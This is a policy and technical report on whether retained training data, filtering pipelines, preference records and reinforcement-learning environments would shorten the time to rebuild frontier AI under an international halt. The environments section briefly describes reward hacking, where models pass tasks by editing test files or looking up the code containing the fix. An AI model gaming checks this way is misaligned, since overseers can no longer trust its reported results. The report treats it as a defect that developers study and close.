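# Retained training data and data pipelines as a means of rebuilding frontier AI

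## What it would mean to rebuild frontier AI after a halt

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China. A restraint agreement is an agreement between states to halt or cap frontier AI development. No such agreement exists, but several groups have drafted one.

Suppose the United States and China signed an agreement to halt frontier AI development, and each also deleted its strongest models. Each government would then want to know how quickly the other could rebuild them. Deleting a model removes only a file. The data centres, the engineers, the training text and the software that cleaned it would all remain unless the agreement covered them too.

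### Reconstitution, breakout and latent assets

Reconstitution means rebuilding a capability that a state gave up under an agreement. Reconstitution time runs from the decision to rebuild until the state regains its previous level of capability. If a government deletes its best model in January 2030, orders its companies to rebuild in January 2032 and has an equally able model that October, its reconstitution time is nine months, counted from the order rather than the deletion.

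Breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control, is the time a violator needs to get from what is permitted to what is forbidden. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb, so that other governments would have time to notice an attempt to build one and react.

A latent asset shortens the time needed to regain a forbidden capability without being one itself. An example is a stored corpus, the text and other material used for pretraining. A corpus cannot answer questions or write code, but a company that still has one does not have to gather and clean the material again.

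Reconstitution is easily confused with breakout, but a state can reconstitute openly after a lawful withdrawal, whereas breakout is a violation and usually secret. A rebuilding state also knows its target is achievable because it has reached it before, while a state that is breaking out may be aiming for a level that nobody has reached. The two overlap when an agreement sets its ceiling below the models that the parties deleted. Reconstitution is then the first stage of breakout, because a state that cheats must rebuild its old model before it can go further. Most of the worry about stored data concerns this first stage.

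### How developers make a model

Developers of a language model start with raw material such as web pages, books and computer code. They discard what is broken, repetitive or worthless and decide how much of each kind to keep. The software, filter models, settings and test results they use for this make up the data pipeline, and its output is the corpus. A program then cuts the corpus into tokens, the units of text that a model processes, each about four characters long in English.

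The next step is pretraining, in which the model begins as a huge set of random numbers, called weights or parameters. The training program feeds it a stretch of the corpus, compares its guess at each next token with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the guess. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. To change that, developers post-train it on examples of good answers and on preference data, which are records of which of several answers people or models judged better. They also use training environments, which are tasks with an automatic check of success, and reinforce whatever behaviour passes the check.

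Training produces a file of weights, which determine what the model does. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model the same day, without doing any training.

A rule of thumb gives the amount of computation in a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model of 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. With a budget of 10^24 FLOP, a developer could train a model of that size on only about 1.7 trillion tokens, or one a tenth as large on about 17 trillion.

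The rule includes the number of tokens but not their quality. Two training runs with the same FLOP total can therefore produce models of quite different ability if one developer has a better corpus. This matters for any agreement that sets its limits in FLOP.

### Three proposals for a halt

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. That is about a third of the estimated 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would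 need prior approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a declared and monitored site. This limit is based on the training thresholds, since a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The draft also restricts research into better training methods.

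The draft would let companies keep running the models they already have and post-train them further, up to 10^23 FLOP. It gives inspectors access to the data used in a monitored run, but its articles on training, chips, research and withdrawal don't require parties to declare or delete a corpus they already hold.

One can estimate the computing time for a reconstitution from a table in the same draft. With 100,000 H100s, fewer than the largest data centres hold, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes under three hours, and a run a hundred times larger takes about twelve days. These figures are optimistic because they assume low-precision arithmetic and chips that work at half their peak speed throughout. Even if the true time were several times longer, a state that kept its chips would spend weeks on the final run. Most of its reconstitution time would go into preparing data, testing recipes on small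 models, and post-training.

Scher and colleagues accept that leaving the chips intact makes the breakout time short. If states dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, they write, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They would still keep the chips because they think inspectors can track them and because people want to use existing AI. Under their proposal, a party that withdrew would have to give twelve months' notice and either surrender its large clusters or disable them under supervision. Scher and colleagues concede that a determined state might ignore these terms, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its bomb despite sanctions.

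Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that AI would keep improving under a cap on compute, because training data and algorithms would get better. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fit under the 10^24 limit in a little over four years. Their research ban is meant to stop this trend, but it would have less effect on improvements that companies had already made and stored.

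The second plan is *AI 2040* (2026), usually called Plan A, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, not a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, is one of its six authors. The plan aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's writing, explains how it would work. The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them all into data centres that each side may audit. *AI 2040* estimates that 98.5% of existing chips could be found, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to become decisive. AI development would then continue under a limit that both countries raise together, until it pauses in the mid-2030s at about the level of the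 most capable humans.

Under Plan A, each side could destroy computing power that the other had built under the deal if the deal collapsed. A third-party summary, *Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)*, lists this step as "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", along with a duty on frontier companies to publish their algorithms. The controls in these accounts apply to chips, data centres, algorithms and the level of capability. A training corpus on ordinary disks in an ordinary building would escape the hardware controls.

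Stored data shorten rebuilding only if they speed up the slowest step. Finke cites about four months as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and twelve months as the fastest planned schedule for one that draws a gigawatt. A state whose chips had been destroyed, and that had to build a data centre first, could gather a new corpus during construction, so it would gain rather little from having kept the old one. Stored data would help a state much more if its chips were intact.

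The third proposal, from September 2026, shortly before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, would control breakout time itself. It would set the ceiling low enough that a skilled and well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from permitted models to gravely dangerous ones, rather than fixing a FLOP limit. "Dangerous" here covers AI that can improve itself without human help or enable an attack with a novel virus. The target is long to allow for error. If an estimate of three years proved to be one, there would still be time to react, but an estimate of one year might prove to be four months. An overseeing authority could relax one control if it tightened another, for instance by allowing a stronger model but fewer chips. It could also lower the ceiling if someone leaked a more efficient training method.

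This proposal is the closest to the situation at the start of this section, because it would have companies destroy the weights of their strongest models, including at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The reasoning is that everyone would then have to start from the best models whose weights are already public, which the proposal estimates are six to eight months behind the leaders. It also estimates that AI that can fully improve itself is only one to two years away at the present pace. Destroying the weights would add at most six to eight months, for a total of between a year and a half and a little over two and a half years. Limits on chips would have to make up any shortfall from the target of two to three years.

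The proposal has no rule on datasets, and its reasoning depends on leaving them out. A company that deleted GPT-6 but kept the corpus, pipeline and test results behind it would start ahead of the best public model, though behind GPT-6. How far ahead is an empirical question.

### Why the speed of rebuilding affects stability

A short rebuilding time matters more because governments can't trust each other, so an agreement holds only while each side has time to respond to the other's cheating. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models that response time in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026).

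There are two countries in it, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up what the leader has already worked out. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it is fast at first and fades as the follower draws near. In the simplest version, with own research at a constant speed a, a gap G and a monthly diffusion share δ, the time to catch a leader that has halted is

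T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

With the numbers Gan chooses, the follower needs twelve months to close a six-month gap, because it must close the last part almost alone.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same. But in Gan's scenario, installed computing power keeps doubling every six months, so the later the follower starts a secret programme, the more chips it has and the faster it can catch up. As the pause goes on, the leader would therefore have less time to notice the cheating and restart, even though nothing visible has changed.

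Monitoring can make up for this up to a point. The amount of monitoring needed to deter cheating is inversely proportional to the time available to catch it. Each government will accept only so much monitoring, because beyond some level it would prefer the race. In Gan's example, the limit is monitoring that would detect ongoing cheating at a rate of 0.0556 times a month.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Can cooperation hold? |
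|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | no |

The two limits meet at month 18.9, when catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. After that, deterrence requires more than either side will accept.

Gan states explicitly that these are scenario values, not estimates. The payoffs are invented for illustration, and the six-month lag and twelve-month catch-up come from the AI Futures Project's judgement. How long cooperation can hold depends heavily on the inputs. It can hold until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but can never begin if monitoring costs twice as much. From the outset, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, which is also too fast for cooperation at the baseline monitoring cost. In every case that started with some response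 time, that time was shorter by month 24.

In the model, latent capacity grows only through computing power, and stored data and weights are not included. But Gan's "latent breakout capacity", which grows while the visible gap stays the same, is close to the idea of a latent asset, and the monitoring formula applies whatever shortens the response time. If a retained corpus cut the response time from twelve months to eight, the monitoring needed would rise by half, to about 0.048 findings a month, which is still feasible in the example. A cut to six months would raise it to 0.064, and the agreement could not start.

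Retained data could also help the honest country respond, which arguably favours keeping it. The response time is the cheat's catch-up time minus the time the other side needs to restart. Gan sets the restart time at zero in the main example; a one-month delay brings the last workable date forward from month 18.9 to 14.8, and a two-month delay brings it to 10.9. If both countries have deleted their strongest models, the honest one must rebuild before it can respond, so its reconstitution time adds to the delay. Data that both sides openly kept would shorten both the cheat's catch-up time and this delay. If it shortened them by the same number of months, the response time would not change.

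The dangerous case is when one country destroys its data and the other only pretends to. The country that cheated could then rebuild quickly, while the honest one would be slow to respond. If nobody could verify deletion, requiring it might therefore leave the honest country worse off than no requirement.

Whether retained data should concern a negotiator depends on whether they would speed up rebuilding frontier AI as much as retained weights would and, if they matter, whether an agreement could limit them.

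## Pretraining corpora and filtering pipelines

A company that deleted its strongest models could still have a raw crawl, a corpus and a data pipeline. The raw crawl is the set of web pages as downloaded, the corpus is the much smaller body of text that the company trained on, and the pipeline turns a crawl into a corpus. These differ enormously in size, and some are far easier to replace than others, so the effect of a rule on "training data" would depend on which of them it covered.

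Frontier companies publish little about their corpora. One of the fullest accounts of a recent corpus comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute built a corpus called Dolma 3 and trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on it. The institute also released the text, the code and the filter models.

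### From web page to training batch

Many open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public collection of web snapshots that began in 2007. Common Crawl gathers pages with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from two weeks of crawling, with about 0.7 billion addresses that earlier crawls had not visited. Dolma 3 uses 104 snapshots, from mid-2013 to the end of 2024. Together they contain 252.6 billion documents, many of which are repeat copies of the same page.

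A crawler saves each page's HTML, the code that tells a browser how to display it, and an extraction program then has to separate the main text from menus and advertisements. Common Crawl supplies its own text version, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), who built the large open corpus FineWeb at the company Hugging Face, found in *The FineWeb Datasets* that it kept too many menus. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) also got better models from other extractors than from Common Crawl's text in *DataComp-LM*, a project for comparing ways to filter web text. They chose an extractor that ran eight times faster than its closest rival. The Allen Institute used the same program, but where it could, it skipped this step and took the text that Li's team had already extracted. This shows how storing partly processed data saves work.

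Rules that need little compute then discard most of the documents. In Dolma 3, a blocklist of addresses removed spam and adult sites, about 0.9% of the original pool. Limits on length removed 40%, tests for too many symbols or too few letters removed 22%, and tests for repeated text removed another 13%. The software also deleted single lines such as "items in cart" and dropped pages left empty (3%). A small language classifier rejected pages it did not recognise as English (2.4%), and a final rule removed pages with many suspect sentences, such as ones full of capitalised words (3.7%). The language test probably removed so little because many foreign pages had already failed an earlier test.

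About 15% of the documents remained at this stage, and removing duplicates cut that number by two thirds. The software computes a hash of each document, a short number that is the same for identical texts, and keeps one document for each hash.

Near copies are harder to find. Someone may have reposted the pruning page with a different footer, and nobody can compare 12.7 billion documents pair by pair. The usual solution is a technique called MinHash. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five tokens. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of different runs that occur in either. MinHash gives each document a short signature, built so that two signatures agree at any one position with probability *s*. Dolma 3's signatures have 26 blocks of 11 positions, and the software treats two documents as possible duplicates if at least one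 whole block agrees. The chance of that is

P = 1 − (1 − s^11)^26

A pair of documents with a similarity of 0.8 has a 90% chance of becoming a candidate, while a pair at 0.6 has a 9% chance. The software then checks the candidates more closely and keeps the most recent version of each document. Finally, it deletes passages of 500 bytes or more that recur across documents, such as standard footers. This last step removed 14% of the remaining text but few whole documents.

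| Stage of Dolma 3's web text | Documents left (billions) | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | 252.6 | 100% |
| After rules and language filter | 38.7 | 15.3% |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 | 5.1% |
| After removal of near copies | 9.8 | 3.9% |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 | 3.8% |
| In the final training mix | at most 3.15 | at most 1.25% |

The last row reflects selection by topic and quality. One classifier assigns each document to one of 24 topics, and the pruning page would probably land in "Home and Hobbies". A second classifier, which the Allen Institute trained to tell good examples from ordinary web text, scores each document's quality. The good examples were mostly chatbot conversations and answers from a forum for simple explanations, so "quality" means something like resemblance to a helpful answer. Within each topic, the software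 sorts documents into 20 tiers by score, discards the bottom 40%, and repeats the best text up to seven times.

The pipeline then combines the web text with material from other sources. To collect academic papers, the Allen Institute ran its own crawl and found 238 million PDF files, of which 108 million passed similar filters. One filter used two language models to find and remove documents, such as bank statements, that contained sensitive personal information.

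| Source | Available (billions of tokens) | In the training mix (billions) | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 13.6% |
| Program code | 137 | 409 | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34 | 152 | 2.6% |
| Research papers with their LaTeX code | 21 | 51 | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.04% |

The code appears about three times in the mix and the mathematical pages more than four times, because there is otherwise too little of either to reach its desired share. Dolma 3 has no books except Wikibooks, although other developers have often used books. When training starts, the program cuts the mix into sequences of 8,192 tokens. The 32-billion-parameter model processed 1,024 sequences, about 8.4 million tokens, before each update to its weights.

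Other open corpora had similar losses. Li and colleagues started with 240 trillion tokens and kept 3.8 trillion, or 1.6%. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering, 20 trillion after removing duplicates and 15 trillion after applying further rules. A classifier for educational value then selected a 1.3-trillion-token subset, FineWeb-Edu. FineWeb has since grown to more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026).

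How many documents a step removes depends on the order of the steps. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a pipeline that cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion by removing exact copies, and then to 39.1 billion by applying a blocklist. Dolma 3's pipeline had a similar number left after applying its filtering rules, but two thirds of those were still exact copies.

The share of web text also varies between training runs. It was 47.8% in a run of 15 trillion tokens by the chip company Nvidia, according to *Nemotron-CC* (2024). *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that Nvidia has since added over 2.5 trillion tokens to its web collection, mostly by having models rewrite existing pages.

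### How much space the data take

A corpus of 15 trillion tokens takes about 60 terabytes, assuming four characters per token and one byte per character, and fits on two 30-terabyte hard drives. Dolma 3's web text takes 36.5 terabytes for 8.1 trillion tokens, or 4.5 bytes per token. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would take 67 terabytes and need a third drive. Li and colleagues' pool of web text takes about 1.5 bytes per token when compressed. If the 15-trillion-token corpus compressed equally well, it would take 23 terabytes and fit on one drive. A cleaned corpus would probably compress less well because it has less repeated text.

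A raw crawl is much larger than a filtered corpus because it includes the HTML of every page and duplicate pages. The August 2026 Common Crawl snapshot alone takes up 93 terabytes compressed, or 396 terabytes uncompressed.

| What a company keeps | Size (terabytes) | 30-terabyte drives |
|---|---|---|
| One raw crawl, compressed (August 2026) | 93 | 4 |
| 104 raw crawls of that size | about 9,700 | about 320 |
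| Extracted text of all Common Crawl data before 2023, compressed | 370 | 13 |
| Corpus of 15 trillion tokens, uncompressed | 60 | 2 |
| Pipeline, with the weights of 70 test models | under 1 | 1 |

The pipeline figure assumes test models the size of FineWeb's, which have 1.7 billion parameters each. At two bytes per parameter, the models together take up about 240 gigabytes. The remaining code, classifiers and results would fit on a memory stick.

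A full set of raw crawls is about 160 times as large as the corpus. Any company with a data centre could store one, but someone who wanted to hide data could carry away the corpus much more easily, and the pipeline more easily still. Extracted text is a compromise, since it keeps nearly everything the later filters use and takes up a small fraction of the space of the raw crawls.

### What can be rebuilt from what

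A company with the raw crawl and the pipeline can regenerate its corpus by running the software again. Dolma 3's rule-based filters and quality scoring took about 1,030 hours on large rented servers and cost about $11,300. A hundred such servers would finish in about ten hours. That price excludes text extraction and deduplication. A heavier classifier costs more to run. Penedo and colleagues needed 6,000 H100 hours to score all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, which comes to $12,000 at the price of $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues use.

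Nobody can regenerate the raw crawl from the corpus, because the discarded documents are gone. A new crawl would capture the web as it is now, not the pages of 2013. Paris and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

Text that filters discard may be more useful to larger models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on unfiltered web text than on any of five filtered versions, if training ran long enough. The experiments used at most 10 billion tokens, so they are weak evidence about frontier training. But they suggest a reason to keep the raw crawl, since a filter that works for one generation of models may remove text that the next could use.

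If a company kept only the pipeline, it could run it on a new crawl to produce a similar corpus, though not with exactly the same documents. With only the corpus, it could retrain its old model but would need a pipeline again to add new text. How much work that would take depends on which parts of the pipeline it had lost.

The code is probably the easiest part to replace. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI have published software that covers the main steps, and a competent team could write its own.

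A company can also easily replace a filter model if it still has good examples to train a new one on. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had an existing language model rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a small model to imitate the ratings and kept every page it scored 3 or above. Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality helped little, and that a very simple classifier beat more elaborate ones if they chose its examples carefully, so the valuable knowledge is which examples to use.

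An old corpus can supply the examples needed to train a new filter. According to Penedo and colleagues, OpenAI filtered web text for GPT-3 with a classifier trained partly on WebText, the GPT-2 corpus. Deleting a filter model but keeping the corpus would therefore achieve little.

Anyone with the finished corpus can recover most of the mixture proportions by counting how much text comes from each source, but finding them the first time takes many small training runs. The Allen Institute trained 30-million-parameter models on different mixes of 3 billion tokens each. It then fitted a formula that predicts test scores from the proportions and used it to find the best mix, with a limit on how often any source could repeat.

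These proportions stay useful when the data change. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray et al., 2026) simulated a project in which developers revised their data five times and ended with 64 categories. Recalculating the whole mix after each revision took 832 small runs. Keeping the old proportions among unaffected categories and recalculating only the rest took 216 runs and gave 95% as much improvement.

The shortcut of reusing old data proportions works less well if old and new data teach the same skills. Adding program code, for instance, changes how many web pages about software a model needs. Even so, the Allen Institute worked out its proportions for web topics on Li and colleagues' corpus before its own corpus, Dolma 3, was finished, and then applied them to Dolma 3. A company that had destroyed its corpus could likewise apply its old proportions to a new one.

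The record of experiments is the hardest part to recover, because a finished pipeline seldom shows why its developers made their choices. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 of their snapshots at once, expecting better models. This left 4 trillion tokens, but the models hardly improved. In a snapshot from 2013, they found that the 10% of text they had kept was worse than the 90% they had removed, so they switched to removing duplicates within each snapshot separately. They also collected over 50 statistics on good and bad text, turned these into 16 candidate filters and kept only three after testing. The final code doesn't show the 13 they rejected.

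A team can also go wrong by applying the same record too literally, because a result about one step can depend on the rest of the pipeline. Removing duplicates across all snapshots worked badly for FineWeb, but Dolma 3's pipeline does this and later repeats the best documents on purpose.

### The cost of building a corpus

Most of the computing reported in published work went into deciding how to filter rather than into the filtering itself. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 test models, which took about 80,000 H100 hours. Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments, and their whole project used about 1 million H100 hours, roughly as many as the main pretraining run of the Allen Institute's 32-billion-parameter model. At $2 an hour, FineWeb's test models would cost about $160,000 and Li's whole project about $2 million.

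For a much smaller model, *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) reports that data selection took 6,800 GPU hours, about 15% of the total for selection and training. Developers can use less compute by combining corpora that others have already filtered. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a mix of 450 billion tokens from four public sources, to which the developers applied only three light filters of their own.

All of Li and colleagues' computing would take about 10 hours on the 100,000 H100s of the earlier example. A real project would take much longer, because developers need the result of one test to design the next. At the Allen Institute, the academic PDFs were ready well after the other sources, so the team had to calculate the proportions of its data sources in three rounds. More chips would do little to shorten such delays. Stored data would save the most time here, because a company that had kept its record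 of experiments could skip many of these rounds.

Individual tests use little enough compute to fall below the FLOP limits an agreement might set. One of FineWeb's standard tests, with 1.7 billion parameters and 28 billion tokens, takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and its longest tests take about 4 × 10^21. MIRI's draft treaty would begin to require approval at 10^22. One run for mixture proportions takes about 5 × 10^17. Small tests can also help predict results for larger models. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of curating data and found a correlation of 0.84 between the results of models with 400 million parameters and those with 7 billion. A state could therefore keep improving its pipeline during a halt without crossing the compute threshold, and only the draft's separate ban on research would prohibit this work.

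Staff time is harder to establish. The Allen Institute names 19 people who worked on acquiring or curating the pretraining data, but most had other jobs on the project as well. If each had spent half a year on the data, the total would be nearly ten person-years, but the institute does not say how long anyone worked on it. FineWeb has only eight authors. The newest pages in Dolma 3 date from December 2024 and the paper on the finished models appeared a year later, so less than a year passed between the last crawl and the finished models, including about seven weeks of pretraining. The team had a head start, since it had built earlier corpora and used other groups' tools.

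AI systems can now do part of the work of cleaning and selecting pretraining data. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) presents a system that inspects a category of text, proposes a way to clean it, tests the proposal on a sample and revises it. The system is meant to spare experts from writing separate rules for hundreds of categories. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) produced a corpus of 504 billion tokens using cleaning strategies that an AI had designed. In *AutoData* (2026), agents search for selection methods and write them as working code.

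It is less clear how far such agents can replace data researchers. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) tested coding agents on curating training data that combined images and text. Within ten attempts they matched strong published methods, but they mostly adjusted details and rarely tried a different approach. They did better when the experimenters made them start each attempt from an earlier published method, and one agent then beat the published methods with a tenth as much data.

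Agents should find it easier to rebuild an old pipeline than to invent a better one, because the target is familiar. A company's own record of experiments would also give agents starting points like those that helped in this test. If so, AI would reduce the staff time needed for reconstitution most for those who had kept good records. The estimate from the Allen Institute's team may already be too high for a company that can use strong agents, though a restraint agreement might remove access to the strongest ones.

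### What outsiders don't know about closed laboratories

All of these figures come from open projects. OpenAI disclosed that it built GPT-2's corpus from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well, and it described GPT-3's filtering in outline. Companies have since often treated their methods as "closely guarded trade secrets", as Penedo and colleagues wrote in 2024. Even for models with public weights, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, Li and colleagues found coarse descriptions of the training data at best.

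OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, so they may have pages that Common Crawl lacks. Outsiders don't know how much of their corpora comes from those crawls, from books, or from licensed and private material. There is no public count of the tokens in their latest corpora, or of the experiments and staff needed to build them.

The storage estimate holds up fairly well despite this. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen 3 models on about six times as many tokens as Olmo 3 used, which implies roughly 35 trillion. Even a corpus of 100 trillion tokens would take only about 400 terabytes uncompressed, or 14 drives. Images, audio and video could take far more space, but companies publish too little about this data for a similar estimate.

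The resources needed for rebuilding are much less certain. Common Crawl and the published pipelines would let a company replace ordinary web text at a known price, but private sources might be expensive or impossible to get again. If a laboratory's filters are also much better than the public ones, rediscovering them could take well over the 1 million H100 hours used in Li's project.

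## Preference data, training environments and stored model outputs

A state that still had its corpus and pipeline could pretrain a new model, but it would then have to repeat the post-training, which has produced much of the recent progress. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and the company's gains over 18 months came from post-training alone. The data for this stage include people's preferences, experts' worked answers, tasks with automatic checks, and the saved output of earlier models. Most of it takes up little storage space, but companies had to pay people or run models to produce it.

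### Preference data

A preference record contains a request, two answers and a judgment of which answer is better. For example, the request might be to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky turns red at sunset. One answer describes how evening light passes through more air, which scatters the blue away. The other gives the formula for the scattering. A labeller marks the first as better, and the company saves the record. The record doesn't include the reason the first answer is better, so a model needs many thousands of records to learn the pattern.

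The older way to use such records is to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to produce a score instead of text. If it gives the preferred answer a score of r₁ and the other r₂, its implied probability that a labeller prefers the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the penalty, −ln P. With scores of 1.2 and 0.2, P is 0.73 and the penalty is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, P is 0.27 and the penalty rises to 1.31. The developer then has the language model answer new requests and reinforces the answers that the reward model scores highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this at OpenAI in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, using comparisons on about 33,000 requests. Labellers preferred the answers of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a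 hundred times larger.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a developer can skip the reward model. Their method divides the model's current probability of giving an answer by its probability when training began, and scores the answer by multiplying the logarithm of that ratio by a small constant. The rest of the formula stays the same. If the constant is 0.1, and training has made the preferred answer about 150 times more likely and the other answer about 150 times less likely, the scores differ by 1 and P is again 0.73.

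Preference records become less useful as models improve. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 models in weekly batches (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). Each new version wrote different answers, so a reward model trained on older answers judged the new ones less reliably. This matters less for reconstitution than for ordinary progress, because the final batches compare answers from a model close to the level the state wants to regain. At 1,000 tokens each, all 1.4 million records would take up less than six gigabytes.

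### Demonstrations and training environments

An expert demonstration is a worked answer for the model to imitate, such as a tax return filled in by an accountant for a fictitious client. Developers train the model to predict the answer, much as in pretraining. Kourabi and Patel describe contractors who also design the tasks, write marking schemes and grade the model's attempts.

A training environment needs no worked answer, because software checks the result. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at laboratories and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a software bug that a model must fix so that certain tests pass. Suppose a calendar library once gave the wrong last day of February in leap years, and its maintainers fixed the bug and wrote tests for it. A developer can turn this into a task by storing the unfixed library, a disk image of a system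 that can run it, a description of the bug, the tests and the maintainers' fix. The model receives the description and the unfixed library, and can read files, edit them and run code. When it stops, the grader copies in the tests, which the model could not access, and awards 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail.

The model attempts the task many times, and training compares the attempts. A common method reinforces each attempt according to its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 16 of 64 attempts pass, each success counts for +1.73 and each failure for −0.58. If all 64 fail, or all pass, the model learns nothing from them. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2–3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%.

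Logs from an old training run are valuable in their own right because they record how often the model passed each task at each stage. A company that had kept them could present the tasks in a suitable order from the start and leave out the ones that never worked.

Many of the software tasks in public collections don't work. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* (July 2026) describes how the company checked such collections. It ran the tests with the reference fix, when they should pass, and again with the code unchanged, when they should fail. For some collections it repeated runs to catch unreliable tests or removed whole groups of broken tasks.

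| Collection | Tasks before checking | Tasks kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

A task can pass these checks and still give misleading scores. Models find ways to score highly without solving the problem, for instance by editing a test file or looking up the later version of the code that contains the fix. Developers call this reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to it as the most important mark of quality. One founder said that achieving this resistance takes many rounds of revision. Prime Intellect also warns of the opposite problem, in which a test requires a particular error message and so fails a correct solution that words the message differently.

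A stored environment that has been used in a full training run is therefore worth more than a new one. Training has already exposed loopholes that models of about the original's capability can find, and the developer has closed those it noticed. A much stronger model might find others, but reconstitution only has to reach the original level.

### Numbers, prices and spending

Prime Intellect has put 23 public collections, containing about 365,000 tasks, into a common format. Roughly 198,000 of the tasks involve software, 137,600 involve searching for information, and 28,600 involve working at the command line. *INTELLECT-3 Technical Report* describes a 106-billion-parameter model that the company trained by reinforcement learning and released with its full recipe and many of its environments. A state that deleted every private environment could still start from this public material.

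Even a fairly small collection of training tasks can improve a model. Prime Intellect and Nvidia trained one of Nvidia's Nemotron models on 2,500 office tasks for about 11 hours on 128 chips, and its score on a test of business software rose from 34.0% to 57.7%, according to Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence*. The training tasks and the test cover the same kind of work, so the model may not have improved much at other work.

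Private environments are where the money goes. Barber and Denain report these prices:

| Item | Usual price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website for a model to practise on | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

They also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million individual tasks. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek trained V3.2 using 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, which would have cost between $5 million and $49 million at the same prices. OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites, which would cost only a few million dollars at $20,000 each.

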